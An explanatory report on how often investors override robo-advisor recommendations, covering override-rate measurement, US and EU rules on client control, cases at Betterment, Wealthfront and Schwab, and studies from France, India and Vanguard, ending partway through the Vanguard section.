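# How often investors override robo-advisors, and whether they do so in market crashes

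## What does a robo-advisor do, and what counts as overriding it?

A robo-advisor is a service that uses an algorithm to recommend or manage an investment portfolio. The client answers some questions online, and the software calculates how much of the money should go into stocks, bonds and cash, usually through low-cost funds that track a market index. Most services then keep trading to maintain that mix as prices move. The US services in Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) charge a median fee of 0.25% of assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional financial adviser.

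A client overrides a robo-advisor by choosing something other than what its algorithm recommends or would do, such as moving to a safer portfolio against the recommendation. Leaving an emailed proposal unanswered can also count as an override, depending on how the service works.

Morningstar puts US assets under digital advice in 2024 at $634 billion to $754 billion, or about 2% of the $36.8 trillion retail market. The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, cites a higher estimate of more than $1 trillion from the firm Condor Capital. Such totals depend on which assets they include. Wealthfront, a listed US robo-advisor, reported $96.6 billion on its platform in June 2026, but only $51.7 billion of that was in managed investments, according to TradeInformer's *Wealthfront posts record $96.6 billion in platform assets as revenue rises 7%*. The other $44.9 billion was in cash accounts, which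 have no stock and bond mix to override. Wealthfront has since passed $100 billion and has more than 1.5 million clients.

Most robo-advisors use simple algorithms. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) cites a survey of 219 services in 28 countries. About 40% used some version of Harry Markowitz's 1952 method, which looks for the highest expected return at a given level of risk, and another 27% picked from a ready-made grid of sample portfolios. When Morningstar asked providers about artificial intelligence for its 2025 report, none foresaw using it to generate recommendations. That may be changing, as *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the brokers Robinhood and Schwab are rolling out AI agents and assistants. The main studies of overrides cover the older, formula-based services.

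### From questionnaire to rebalancing

A new client starts by answering questions about things like age, investing experience and when they will need the money, and often about how likely they are to sell in a falling market. The software uses the answers to assign a risk profile, which determines the portfolio. E-Trade's service has six risk levels, Schwab's has 12 and Wealthfront's has 20. Each profile has a target allocation, the percentages of stocks, bonds and cash that the algorithm is set to hold. A bold client might get 90% stocks and 10% bonds, and a cautious client 40% stocks and 60% bonds. Once the client signs up and deposits money, the service buys funds in those proportions. If the client brings an existing portfolio, the service may first sell holdings that don't fit the target allocation.

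The target mix is less scientific than this procedure suggests, because it depends partly on the firm. Bianchi and Brière cite a comparison of 53 American and German robo-advisors in which a "moderate" profile held 56% in stocks on average, but anywhere from 14% to 100% depending on the firm. They also cite an experiment in which 100 potential investors answered three banks' questionnaires and only 23% came out with a consistent profile. A client who rejects a recommended mix may therefore want one that a competitor would have recommended, so an override is not necessarily a departure from a known right answer.

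After the purchase, price changes move the portfolio's allocation away from its target. This gap is called drift, and trading to close it is called rebalancing.

Suppose a portfolio of 10,000 is at its target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Stocks then fall by 30%, from 6,000 to 4,200, while bonds stay at 4,000. The portfolio is now worth 8,200 and stocks make up 51.2% of it, a drift of 8.8 percentage points. To bring stocks back to 60%, or 4,920, the algorithm must sell 720 of bonds and buy 720 of stocks.

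The general rule for a portfolio like this one is short. If it starts at a value V with a share w in stocks, and stocks fall by a fraction d, the purchase that restores the target is

w × (1 − w) × d × V

which here is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 720. The purchase grows in step with the fall. Rebalancing in a crash means buying what has just fallen, and buying more of it the further it has fallen. If stocks then drop another 10%, the client who rebalanced is 72 worse off than one who left the portfolio alone. If they climb back to their old price, that client is about 309 better off. Nobody knows at the time which of these is coming, and it is easy to see why a nervous client might want to stop the trade.

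The rebalancing rule determines when the service trades. Under calendar rebalancing, it trades on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter. Under threshold rebalancing, it trades whenever drift exceeds a set limit, and Morningstar gives 5 percentage points as a typical figure. Services often combine the two. According to My Money Blog's *Vanguard Digital Advisor Services (VDAS) Review*, Vanguard's older hybrid service checked portfolios once a quarter and traded only if they were more than 5% off target, while its newer automated service uses the same band but checks every day.

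The difference matters in a fast crash. In the 60/40 portfolio, stocks have to fall by about 18.5% before drift reaches five points. A service that checks daily and trades all the way back to the target would then buy about 444 of stocks. It would not trade again by the time stocks were down 30% in total, because the new drift would be under four points. A service that checks quarterly would do nothing until its next scheduled check. If the market fell and recovered between checks, the service might not trade at all, and its clients would have no rebalancing trade to refuse.

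### Who gives the order

According to Brookings, a US research institute, the main differences between robo-advisors include how far they personalise advice, whether a human is involved, and how free the client is to deviate from the plan. The client's freedom to deviate matters most for counting overrides, and it depends on whether each trade needs the client's consent.

Some tools only give advice, and the client decides whether to place the trades. Financial Engines, founded in 1996, began this way, and Morningstar's *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023) counts it as a true robo-advisor only from when it started managing the money itself. Its successor company still runs an advice-only tool, Personal Online Advisor, for members of some workplace retirement plans at Vanguard.

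In an approval design, the algorithm proposes a trade and makes it only if the client accepts. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied such a service, which a large French asset manager introduced into employee savings plans in August 2017. (The data come from Amundi, where Brière works.) The software builds a profile of the employee and shows the proposed allocation next to the current one. If the employee accepts, it makes the change. If the portfolio later drifts too far from its target, an email prompts the employee to log in and rebalance. The employee can ignore the email, and can change the allocation again the day after accepting it.

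In an automatic design, by contrast, the algorithm trades unless the client steps in. Vanguard Digital Advisor, launched in 2019, is an example. Under the service agreement, Vanguard has discretion over enrolled accounts, and the client cannot place individual buy or sell orders in them. A client who dislikes what the algorithm is doing has to change the inputs or remove the account from the service.

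Hybrid robo-advisors add a human adviser, and Morningstar now regards them as the norm. They differ in whether the client must approve decisions, and Vanguard (2024) offers both kinds. Its Personal Advisor, launched in June 2022, adds consultations to Digital Advisor and trades at its own discretion. In the older Personal Advisor Services, the client and an adviser agree on a plan, which Vanguard will not implement or change without the client's approval (Vanguard, 2021). Vanguard then rebalances quarterly, as needed, under the authority the client has already given. This service therefore has an approval design for the plan and an automatic design for the trades that maintain it, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

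### Kinds of override

The most visible kind is a change to the risk profile or the allocation. Some services keep this on a short leash: E-Trade and Wells Fargo let clients move only one risk level up or down from the recommended one. Others invite changes. Most robo-advisors hold a fixed mix of stocks and bonds for as long as the profile stays the same, which leaves clients to reduce their own risk as they get older, and Betterment and Fidelity Go prompt them to retake the questionnaire at least once a year. (Betterment and Vanguard Digital Advisor also offer portfolios that grow more cautious by themselves as the goal approaches.)

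This makes profile changes hard to interpret. Someone who retakes the questionnaire because retirement is now five years away has given the algorithm new information and is following its advice. Someone who picks a lower risk level than the one recommended has overridden it. The distinction is less clear when a client retakes the questionnaire during a crash and gives gloomier answers. The software treats those answers as facts about the client, but the client may equally be using them to sell stocks.

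Clients can also override how the portfolio is maintained. They can decline or ignore a rebalancing proposal if the service requires their approval, or switch off automatic rebalancing if the product allows it. They can also withdraw some or all of their money, or close the account. Closing the account stops everything the algorithm does, including the parts the client was happy with.

Some overrides require action and some don't. Suppose two clients both hold the 60/40 portfolio from the example, and neither reads email or logs in during the month when stocks fall 30%. One client's robo-advisor needs approval to trade, so the proposal to buy 720 of stocks lapses, the portfolio stays at 51.2% stocks, and the client is recorded as not following the algorithm. The other's trades automatically, so the purchase goes through and the client is recorded as following it, though both clients behaved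 identically. Overriding by doing nothing still affects the portfolio, but it is weak evidence that the client disagreed with the algorithm, just as complying by doing nothing is weak evidence that the client agreed. It therefore makes little sense to compare raw override rates between approval and automatic designs.

Withdrawals raise a different problem, because clients also take money out to spend it. Wealthfront's clients save for down payments and emergencies as well as for retirement. A client who withdraws $2,000 to cover the rent after losing a job has not disputed the target allocation, and the algorithm keeps the remaining money at 60/40. If the client withdraws the same $2,000 because stocks look likely to keep falling, that overrides the algorithm's decision about how much to hold in stocks. The transaction record is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires other information,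 such as whether the client spent the money or moved it to another broker, or what the client said in a survey. The problem is worst in a crash that comes with a recession, because more clients need cash at the same time as more of them fear further losses.

### The override rate

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by either the number of opportunities to override or the number of client-months in which an override was possible. A client-month is one client enrolled for one month. Published figures also use other denominators, and the choice of denominator can change the rate by more than a factor of ten.

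A hypothetical approval-design service has 1,000 clients with $50 million between them. Over a year it sends 500 rebalancing alerts, and clients ignore 300 of them. The ignored alerts go to 250 clients, who tend to have small accounts and hold $5 million in total.

| Denominator | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Clients | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Assets | $5 million of $50 million | 10% |
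| Client-months | 300 of 12,000 | 2.5% |

All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per alert measures how clients respond when the algorithm prompts them. The rate per client depends on the length of the study, because far more people will ignore at least one alert over five years than over one. The rate by assets mostly reflects the behaviour of wealthy clients. The rate per client-month suits automatic designs, where clients can step in at any time and there are no alerts to count. It also suits attrition, the rate at which clients leave, but the time unit matters because a service that loses 1% of its clients each month loses about 11% over a year.

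In a crash, the choice of denominator alone can make clients appear to override more often. Suppose that in the next year falling markets push the number of alerts from 500 to 2,000, and clients still ignore 60% of them. The override rate per alert is unchanged, but the rate per client-month rises from 2.5% to 10%. Someone looking only at the rate per client-month would wrongly conclude that clients lost faith in the algorithm when markets fell.

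An override rate also depends on who counts as a client. By November 2018, 646,884 people worked for employers with access to the French service that Bianchi and Brière studied. Of these, 189,918 signed an agreement to begin the process, and 14,635 subscribed. So 98% of the employees, and 92% of those who signed, did not subscribe, but neither figure is an override rate in the sense used here. Most of the employees never began the profiling, so they had no recommended allocation to reject. Those who began and then stopped may have disliked the proposed portfolio, but some may have objected to the fee, which the employee pays.

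## What control do clients keep, in law and in the product?

A US client who uses an automatic investment service can usually withdraw their money and forbid particular investments, but has no general legal right to choose what the algorithm buys. The relevant rule is Rule 3a-4 under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the law that governs mutual funds. A robo-advisor that runs the same few portfolios for thousands of people looks a lot like a mutual fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the rule so that such services would not have to register as mutual funds, provided they manage each account individually. The SEC's *Status of Investment Advisory Programs Under the Investment Company Act of 1940* (1997) was published years before the first robo-advisors, but it describes programs that serve many clients with relatively small amounts to invest,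 which fits robo-advisors well.

### The legal minimum

*Status of investment advisory programs*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), lists the conditions. The service must ask about the client's finances and goals when the account opens, and invite the client to set restrictions. It must contact the client at least once a year to ask whether anything has changed. Every quarter it must send a statement of all activity in the account and a written reminder that the client can report changes or add restrictions. Someone who knows the account must be reasonably available to talk to the client. The client keeps the right to withdraw cash or securities to the same extent as if they held them outside the program.

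Under the rule, clients can name securities, or types of security, that the service must not buy or must sell, but they can't require it to buy anything. A client with a 60/40 portfolio could probably rule out tobacco shares, but could not insist on a 40/60 portfolio. The restrictions must also be "reasonable", which the rule doesn't define, so a service might well refuse a client who tried to ban all stocks in the middle of a crash. The rule doesn't give clients a right to suspend rebalancing.

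Rule 3a-4 is also a safe harbor, so a firm that meets its conditions knows it won't be treated as a mutual fund. A firm can also organise its service differently and argue that it still isn't one. Firms therefore have a strong reason to provide the protections in the rule, but this is somewhat weaker than every client having a right to them from every robo-advisor.

In February 2017 SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisors, which the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints in full. Most of the guidance concerns disclosure. The staff suggested telling clients that the algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions, or more often than they expect. They also suggested describing any circumstances in which the firm itself would override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market.

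The guidance also covers clients who reject the recommended portfolio. Many services let them do this with a slider or a risk score, often without anyone to discuss the choice with. The staff worried that a client would end up in a portfolio the firm itself thought unsuitable, and suggested an explanation or a pop-up warning. They did not ask firms to block the change. The guidance isn't binding, because it is the staff's view and the commission neither approved nor disapproved it.

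Very little of this has changed since. As of June 2026, the text of Rule 3a-4 still cites only its 1997 adoption. The most relevant proposed change, from July 2023, addressed conflicts of interest in the use of predictive analytics and AI. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it aimed to stop firms from using such technology to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) records the proposal's formal withdrawal in June 2025.

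More protection for clients doesn't seem to be on the way. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) notes that the SEC labels every item on its investment management agenda "deregulatory", and its summary mentions no change to Rule 3a-4. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026), a partial list published in August, doesn't mention one either. In July 2026, the SEC proposed letting advisers deliver some required information electronically without first getting the client's consent, as Proskauer's *SEC Proposes New E-Delivery Framework for Investor Communications* explains. That would probably change little for people who signed up on a website or an app.

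EU law puts more weight on the firm's duty to choose suitable investments than on the client's power to intervene. Under the MiFID II directive and its 2017 implementing regulation, a firm that advises on or manages investments must find out what the client knows, what losses they can bear and how much risk they will tolerate. It must not recommend or make a trade that doesn't suit them. The firm is still responsible for this when it uses an algorithm.

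The same regulation requires portfolio managers to tell a client when the portfolio has lost 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. In a 60/40 portfolio whose bonds hold steady, the first notice is due when stocks have fallen by about 17%. Under a five-point threshold, rebalancing begins when they have fallen by 18.5%. The notice could therefore arrive just before the algorithm buys more stocks, when a nervous client may be least willing to be patient.

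The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, revised its suitability guidelines in 2023. It asks robo-advisors to explain how far humans are involved and how the client's answers affect the portfolio. It also suggests that firms check whether a client's profile has changed too often, or too soon after the last change. ESMA is mainly worried that firms will coax clients into new answers so that a product appears to suit them. The same check would also catch a frightened client who retakes the questionnaire every week during a crash.

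### What the services allow

Most services offer controls that the law doesn't require, above all a way to change the risk profile. Some make this much easier than others. As of 2020, Wealthfront's software allowed one risk-score change a month, and the company encouraged anyone who tried to make more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager, according to a company statement quoted in *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019).

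Around 2017, three hybrid services (Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, Capital One Investing and Personal Capital) required clients to speak to an adviser before changing their risk profile. Personal Capital also required a conversation before a client could start a withdrawal. Betterment had no such requirement, but its website displayed the deposit button prominently and kept the withdrawal option under tabs. The products have since changed, but these details matter for interpreting data from the period. If an adviser talked a panicked caller out of selling, the transaction record would show no override.

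Clients of the French robo-advisor Yomoni have far fewer options. Boulu-Reshef and Jones explain in *Good old lockdown* that clients can deposit money, withdraw it or change their risk profile, while the service does all the rebalancing. A client can't keep the target allocation and opt out of buying stocks when they fall.

Still, three options can give clients considerable control. Yomoni's algorithm recommends one of ten profiles, but the client can choose another. Profile 1 holds only money market assets, so a client can get out of stocks and bonds entirely without closing the account. Someone counting only closures would miss this, even though the client has rejected the recommended level of risk about as completely as possible.

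Vanguard Digital Advisor clients have a similarly limited choice. Capponi and colleagues treat this as typical of long-term robo-advisors, whose clients can adjust the overall level of risk but can't choose which parts of the portfolio change as a result. They call this a low level of discretion. That seems right for the contents of the portfolio, but the overall level of risk is the control that matters to a client who is only deciding how much to hold in stocks during a crash.

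### Three cases

On 24 June 2016, the morning after the UK voted to leave the EU, Betterment suspended trading from the market's opening until about noon in New York, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Betterment said it wanted to protect clients from volatile prices and high trading costs. Clients still had the right to withdraw, but anyone who asked to sell at the opening had to wait. An investor holding the same funds in an ordinary brokerage account could have sold at once.

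US stocks fell by about 3.6% that day and were back above their pre-vote level about two weeks later, so some of those clients may have been glad of the delay, but they had still lost control of the timing. Rule 3a-4 sets no deadline for carrying out a withdrawal. A few hours hardly matter to someone saving for retirement, but they matter much more to someone trying to get out during a crash. The SEC staff suggested that firms disclose when they might halt trading eight months after this delay.

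Wealthfront's case concerned consent to a new investment. In February 2018 the company launched its own risk-parity fund, which spreads risk more evenly across asset classes and uses derivatives to increase its exposure. Wealthfront put up to 20% of the portfolio into the fund for clients with taxable accounts of at least $100,000, unless they opted out. The fund at first charged 0.5% a year, on top of Wealthfront's 0.25% fee. After complaints, the company halved the fund's charge.

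An opt-out gives clients the kind of veto that Rule 3a-4 describes, but it only works for those who notice the change. Clients who ignored the email ended up with a more complicated portfolio and paid more, so a low opt-out rate would have been poor evidence that clients wanted the fund.

Clients of Schwab Intelligent Portfolios couldn't refuse the cash portion of their portfolios, which ranged from 6% to 29.4%. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to an SEC order, Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that a disciplined investment method had set the cash level, although its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave them with lower returns for the same risk. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's charges,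 without admitting or denying the findings.

A right to forbid purchases does little for a client who wants less cash, because that client is asking the service to buy more of something else, which Rule 3a-4 lets it decline to do. Changing the risk profile would alter the amount of cash, but it would also change the stocks and bonds. A client who switched to a more cautious profile in a falling market would generally have ended up with more cash at Schwab's bank. Clients could completely override the cash allocation only by leaving. They could hardly object to the reason for the cash without knowing it, and the SEC's case was about what Schwab had failed to tell them.

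### How often should the algorithm ask?

Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model to study whether a service should limit how often clients can change their profiles, as Wealthfront does. Their algorithm is designed to match the portfolio to the client's risk aversion, meaning how much extra return the client needs in exchange for extra risk. The algorithm can track changes in risk aversion that come with age and the economy on its own, but it needs the client's input to account for private events, such as a new job.

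The trouble is that the client's answer also depends on how the market has been doing:

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × m)

Here m is the average monthly amount by which stocks have beaten expectations since the last consultation, and β is how strongly the client reacts. Suppose β = 4 and stocks do 10 percentage points worse than expected in one month. If the algorithm consults the client every month, the client reports risk aversion 49% above its true level. If it consults every four months and stocks matched expectations in the other three, m is only −2.5% and the exaggeration is about 11%. Since the share in stocks is roughly proportional to one divided by risk aversion, a client who should hold 60% in stocks would hold about 40% with monthly consultations and 54% with consultations every four months.

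Asking less often dilutes the reaction to recent returns but leaves the algorithm with older information. The paper gives an approximate formula for the average gap between the risk tolerance that the algorithm acts on and the client's true one:

gap ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + s²)]

Here φ is the number of months between consultations, σ is the monthly volatility of stocks, and s is the typical size of a private change in risk aversion. The monthly chance of such a change is p, and q = p(φ − 1)/2 is roughly the chance that the client's circumstances have changed since the last consultation. As φ rises, the terms containing β shrink and q grows.

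With β = 4 and values the paper uses in its illustrations (annual volatility of 20%, a 5% monthly chance of a private change and s = 0.64), the formula gives these results:

| Months between consultations | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 14.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% |
| 6 | 13.0% |
| 12 | 18.0% |

Asking clients every four months is best, and asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on a β chosen for illustration, but the direction of the effects is more robust. A client who reacts more strongly to returns should be consulted less often, and one whose life changes more often should be consulted more. More volatile markets also call for longer gaps, even though that is when clients are most likely to want a say. If annual volatility doubles to 40%, the best interval in this example rises from four months to seven.

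Much of this follows from Capponi and colleagues' assumption that the distortion in the client's answer is the client overriding the algorithm. Within the model, an override prompted by recent returns is therefore always a mistake. They also assume that private changes are independent of the market, which is hard to accept for a crash like March 2020, when many people lost income in the same weeks that stocks fell. An algorithm that waited four months to ask them would have missed this change in their circumstances. A sensible compromise might be to let clients report a change in circumstances at any time, but slow down changes that rest only on a new attitude to risk.

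The paper then examines whether the algorithm should sometimes go against the client's wishes. It compares three strategies over ten simulated years. All three hold 60% in stocks while the economy grows. In recessions, the first cuts stocks to 42%, as a client who grows more cautious would want, the second stays at 60%, and the third raises stocks to 78%.

| Stocks in a recession | Average total return | Average annual return | Loss in the worst 1% of outcomes |
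|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 74% | 5.3% | at least 11.7% |
| 60% | 88% | 6.1% | at least 11.8% |
| 78% | 104% | 6.8% | at least 13.4% |

Following the client lowers returns by about 0.8 percentage points a year compared with holding steady, and hardly reduces the worst losses. In the paper, cutting stocks in a recession also lowers the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility) by more than an equal increase would raise it. Capponi and colleagues therefore favour keeping a fixed mix through the cycle, and suggest showing clients figures like these to persuade them.

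These gains depend on stocks doing better in recessions than in good times. Based on historical averages, the simulation sets the expected return on stocks at 13.7% a year in a recession and 8.1% otherwise. It also assumes that everyone can tell whether the economy is in a recession. In practice, a recession is often well under way before anyone is sure of it, but that is also a reason to doubt that clients could time their own exits.

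A more basic problem with overruling the client here is that the model counts greater caution in a recession as part of the client's true risk aversion, whereas in the consultation problem the algorithm was meant to correct for a temporary reaction. An algorithm that holds 60% in stocks despite that caution is overruling a real preference because the expected return is higher. A client could understand the figures and still prefer to hold 42%.

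## How often do clients reject or change the recommended allocation?

When a service makes it easy to pick a different portfolio, a large minority of clients do so. At one French robo-advisor, clients rejected the recommended risk profile in 45% of new contracts. Almost four-fifths of those changes were towards more risk, so fear of the stock market explains few of them. Two better-known studies, of an Indian brokerage and of Vanguard's hybrid service, measure in detail how algorithms change people's portfolios, but neither gives a comparable rate.

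### Recommended and chosen profiles in France

The French figure comes from *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026), which keeps the company's name confidential by agreement. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts for assurance-vie, a tax-favoured savings plan. Each client answered a questionnaire and received a recommended profile between 2 and 10. Before confirming, the client could open a "Modify" panel that showed the other profiles side by side.

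Clients kept the recommendation in 2,552 contracts (55%), chose a riskier profile in 1,645 (35%) and chose a safer one in 448 (10%). The acceptance rate depended heavily on what the algorithm had recommended:

| Recommended profile | Share in stocks | Clients who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 15% to 50% | roughly 80% to 90% |
| 7 | 60% | under 70% |
| 8 | 70% | under 50% |
| 9 | 80% | under 40% |
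| 10 | 100% | roughly 80% to 90% |

Acceptance at profile 10 is high partly because clients cannot choose a higher profile. But clients with cautious recommendations could have moved up, and they mostly kept the recommended profile. Disagreement is concentrated among clients who were already fairly risk-tolerant and wanted still more risk. Profiles 7 to 9 account for about 72% of the contracts, so they largely determine the overall rate.

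Many of these clients chose profile 10, which is all stocks. Nearly three-quarters of those who turned down profile 8 chose it over the 70% stock allocation they were offered. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many had decided on an all-stock portfolio before they saw the recommendation. A much smaller group chose far less stock than recommended. About a third of the clients who turned down profile 10 chose profile 4, which is 30% stocks.

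The 45% probably underestimates how many people disagreed with the algorithm, because it covers only signed contracts and leaves out anyone who disliked the proposed portfolio and closed the browser. The company didn't allow the researchers to publish how many people started the process. People also often went through the process more than once, and a client who kept changing their answers until the algorithm recommended profile 10 would count as having accepted its advice.

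The dates of the experiment are also confidential, so readers can't check whether stocks had been rising. A strong market might have encouraged clients to take more risk, and clients of the same service could behave very differently after a crash.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explaining the recommendation would make people more likely to accept it. They randomly assigned users to the standard page or one with an added bar chart, which showed how a typical person with the user's profile scored on investment horizon, need for cash, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Acceptance was 55.3% with the chart and 54.6% without it. Given the sample sizes, the chart is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about four percentage points.

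The chart described the average client in a category and didn't show how a particular answer had changed an individual client's score. A more personal explanation might work better. But clients who arrive wanting 100% stocks may understand why the algorithm suggests 70% and still disagree.

Acceptance was more clearly associated with the device people used. Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting than computer users, after adjusting for factors such as age, income, financial knowledge and the recommended profile. If half of a group of computer users accepted, about 58% of similar phone users would. First-time users also had about 39% higher odds of accepting than returning users. Neither comparison was randomised, but both are consistent with some people quickly tapping the default option. Phone users also opened the "Modify" panel less often, so many of them may never have compared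 the recommendation with anything else.

### What does a different choice mean?

*Algorithmic vs. Human Portfolio Choice* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and von Wilczur, 2022) studied the recommendations made by Yomoni, a French robo-advisor with ten risk profiles, and the risk its users then chose. The results appear in Institut Louis Bachelier's *Review of the workshop Financial advice, Profiling and Portfolio Choice of Households*, which does not report how often users accepted the recommendations. It reports that the recommendations broadly agree with portfolio theory and depend strongly on users' answers about financial risk-taking, although the algorithm uses many kinds of information.

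Boulu-Reshef and Jones used Yomoni data that include both the recommended and the chosen profile for 36,337 clients from 2015 to 2022. These data could be used to calculate how often clients chose a different profile from the one recommended, although the paper is about deposits and withdrawals. Yomoni funds the research programme behind this work, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's *PREF* (2024). One of the programme's stated questions is which decisions customers should control and which they should delegate.

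Because risk questions carry so much weight, a recommendation of 70% stocks is partly the client's own opinion, adjusted for things like age and savings. This makes it hard to tell what a client who picks 100% instead is overriding. They may be rejecting the adjustment, or they may have found that a question about hypothetical losses didn't capture what they wanted.

The design of the questionnaire can also affect clients' answers. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, a 2026 conference paper, surveyed experienced US investors with risk-tolerance questions like those robo-advisors use. The order of the answer choices significantly changed what people picked. If listing the cautious answers first makes a client seem more risk-averse than they are, choosing a riskier profile corrects an error. The opposite order could lead a client who accepts the recommendation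 to take too much risk.

### The Indian brokerage

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies Portfolio Optimizer, a free tool that an Indian brokerage launched in July 2015 for clients who picked their own stocks. The tool recommends trades, which go ahead only if the client approves them.

The optimizer uses Markowitz's method, known as mean-variance optimization, which takes advantage of the fact that stocks don't all move together. For two stocks with volatilities σ₁ and σ₂, correlation ρ, and a share w of the money in the first,

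portfolio variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

If both stocks have a volatility of 30% and their correlation is 0.3, splitting the money equally gives a variance of 0.0585, or a volatility of about 24%. The investor has cut the risk by about a fifth without buying safer stocks.

The optimizer does this for the client's whole stock portfolio, plus up to 15 other heavily traded Indian stocks that the brokerage selects. By default it looks for the weights with the highest Sharpe ratio. Clients could set their own target for risk or return, but did so in fewer than 5% of cases. The tool doesn't allow short selling (betting on a stock to fall), so a stock that would otherwise get a negative weight gets a weight of zero, and the tool advises the client to sell it.

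The optimizer uses three years of daily prices to estimate how stocks move together. Thirty stocks form 435 pairs, and some will by chance look more or less correlated than they really are. The software reduces this problem with shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards a more typical value. Three years is still rather short, and D'Acunto and colleagues warn that the tool probably favours stocks that have recently done well. Clients might therefore have had good reason to ignore some of its suggestions.

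After calculating the weights, the tool shows the client how the current and proposed portfolios compare on risk and return. It also prepares all the trades needed to move from one to the other, which the client can place with one click. This was meant to make clients more likely to act on advice than they had been. In a German experiment reported in *Is unbiased financial advice to retail investors sufficient?* (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2012), only about 5% of clients offered free advice took it, and those who did hardly followed it. In an earlier draft of the Indian study, D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that acting on such advice may have been too complicated.

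This makes the Indian brokerage a good place to measure how often people follow advice when doing so takes only a click. But the 2018 paper doesn't report what share of users carried out all, some or none of the proposed trades. The researchers had the weights the tool proposed to each client and a record of each client's trades, so they could probably have calculated this.

The closest substitute is the share of users whose number of stocks changed between the month before they first used the tool and the month after. Among users who had held one or two stocks, about 38% held more afterwards and 5% held fewer. Among those who had held more than ten, about 22% held more and 24% held fewer. More than half of each group held the same number of stocks as before.

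A client could follow the tool exactly by changing the amount in each stock, or by swapping one stock for another, without changing the number of stocks they held, so these figures don't show that more than half of users rejected the advice. Other clients may have bought a stock that month for unrelated reasons. Still, the figures make it unlikely that nearly everyone with one or two stocks clicked the button, because the tool would usually have proposed adding some.

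### Who answered the phone?

People who try a portfolio tool may already be planning to change their portfolio, so a before-and-after comparison could include changes they would have made without it. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's phone records from days when its human advisers called clients to promote the optimizer. They compared clients who answered and used the optimizer during the call with clients whom the advisers tried to reach on the same day but who didn't pick up and didn't use the optimizer for 30 days.

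The table shows both comparisons. Brackets mark changes that could easily be zero, using the conventional 5% threshold.

| Average change after using the optimizer | Before and after | Compared with missed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks held | +0.16 | (+0.34) |
| Monthly volatility relative to the market | −0.6 points | (+0.2 points) |
| Monthly return relative to the market | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |
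| Monthly trading fees | +155 rupees | (+319 rupees) |
| Days with a login per month | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Tendency to sell winners rather than losers | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |

The effects differed greatly depending on how many stocks clients already held. In the before-and-after comparison, clients who started with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held. Their volatility fell the most, and their returns improved. Clients who already held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, traded more and paid higher fees, with no clear gain in returns. In the phone comparison, the number of stocks also rose for clients who had held up to five and fell for those who had held more than ten.

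The phone comparison doesn't confirm the fall in volatility, the main benefit a diversification tool should provide. It also shows an extra return of 3.1 percentage points in a single month, based on only 542 clients. That seems too large to come from better diversification, especially when risk didn't fall.

The tool also reduced some common trading mistakes. Before using it, clients were about two percentage points more likely to sell a stock that had gained than one that had lost, a habit known as the disposition effect. Afterward, the gap shrank by about 30%, and clients became less inclined to sell their best-performing stock. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that some of this change could come from the algorithm's own trades, which don't have these biases, so it isn't clear how much clients learned.

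The phone comparison leaves out clients who answered the call and then declined to use the optimizer, so it can't show how often people refuse an algorithm that a human adviser offers them by phone. The two groups are also less comparable, because those who used the optimizer had shown some willingness to take the advice, while those who missed the call include both willing and unwilling clients. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would have been a cleaner test and would have kept the refusals in the data.

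Even among the roughly 265,500 clients who made at least one trade during the study, only 11,265 (about 4%) used the optimizer, and the typical user tried it once. Most of the clients who didn't use it never saw a recommendation they could reject.

### Vanguard's clients

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and then joined Vanguard Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017. This is Vanguard's older hybrid service, and it places the trades itself. (Rossi is an unpaid consultant to Vanguard, and Utkus worked there until 2020.) The clients were fairly wealthy, with a median portfolio of $407,652.

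The algorithm assigned each client to one of five paths for adjusting risk over time, based on risk tolerance and when they would need the money. Once clients had approved a plan with an adviser, the average portfolio changed a lot:

| | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash and money market funds | 19% | 2% |
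| Annual fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

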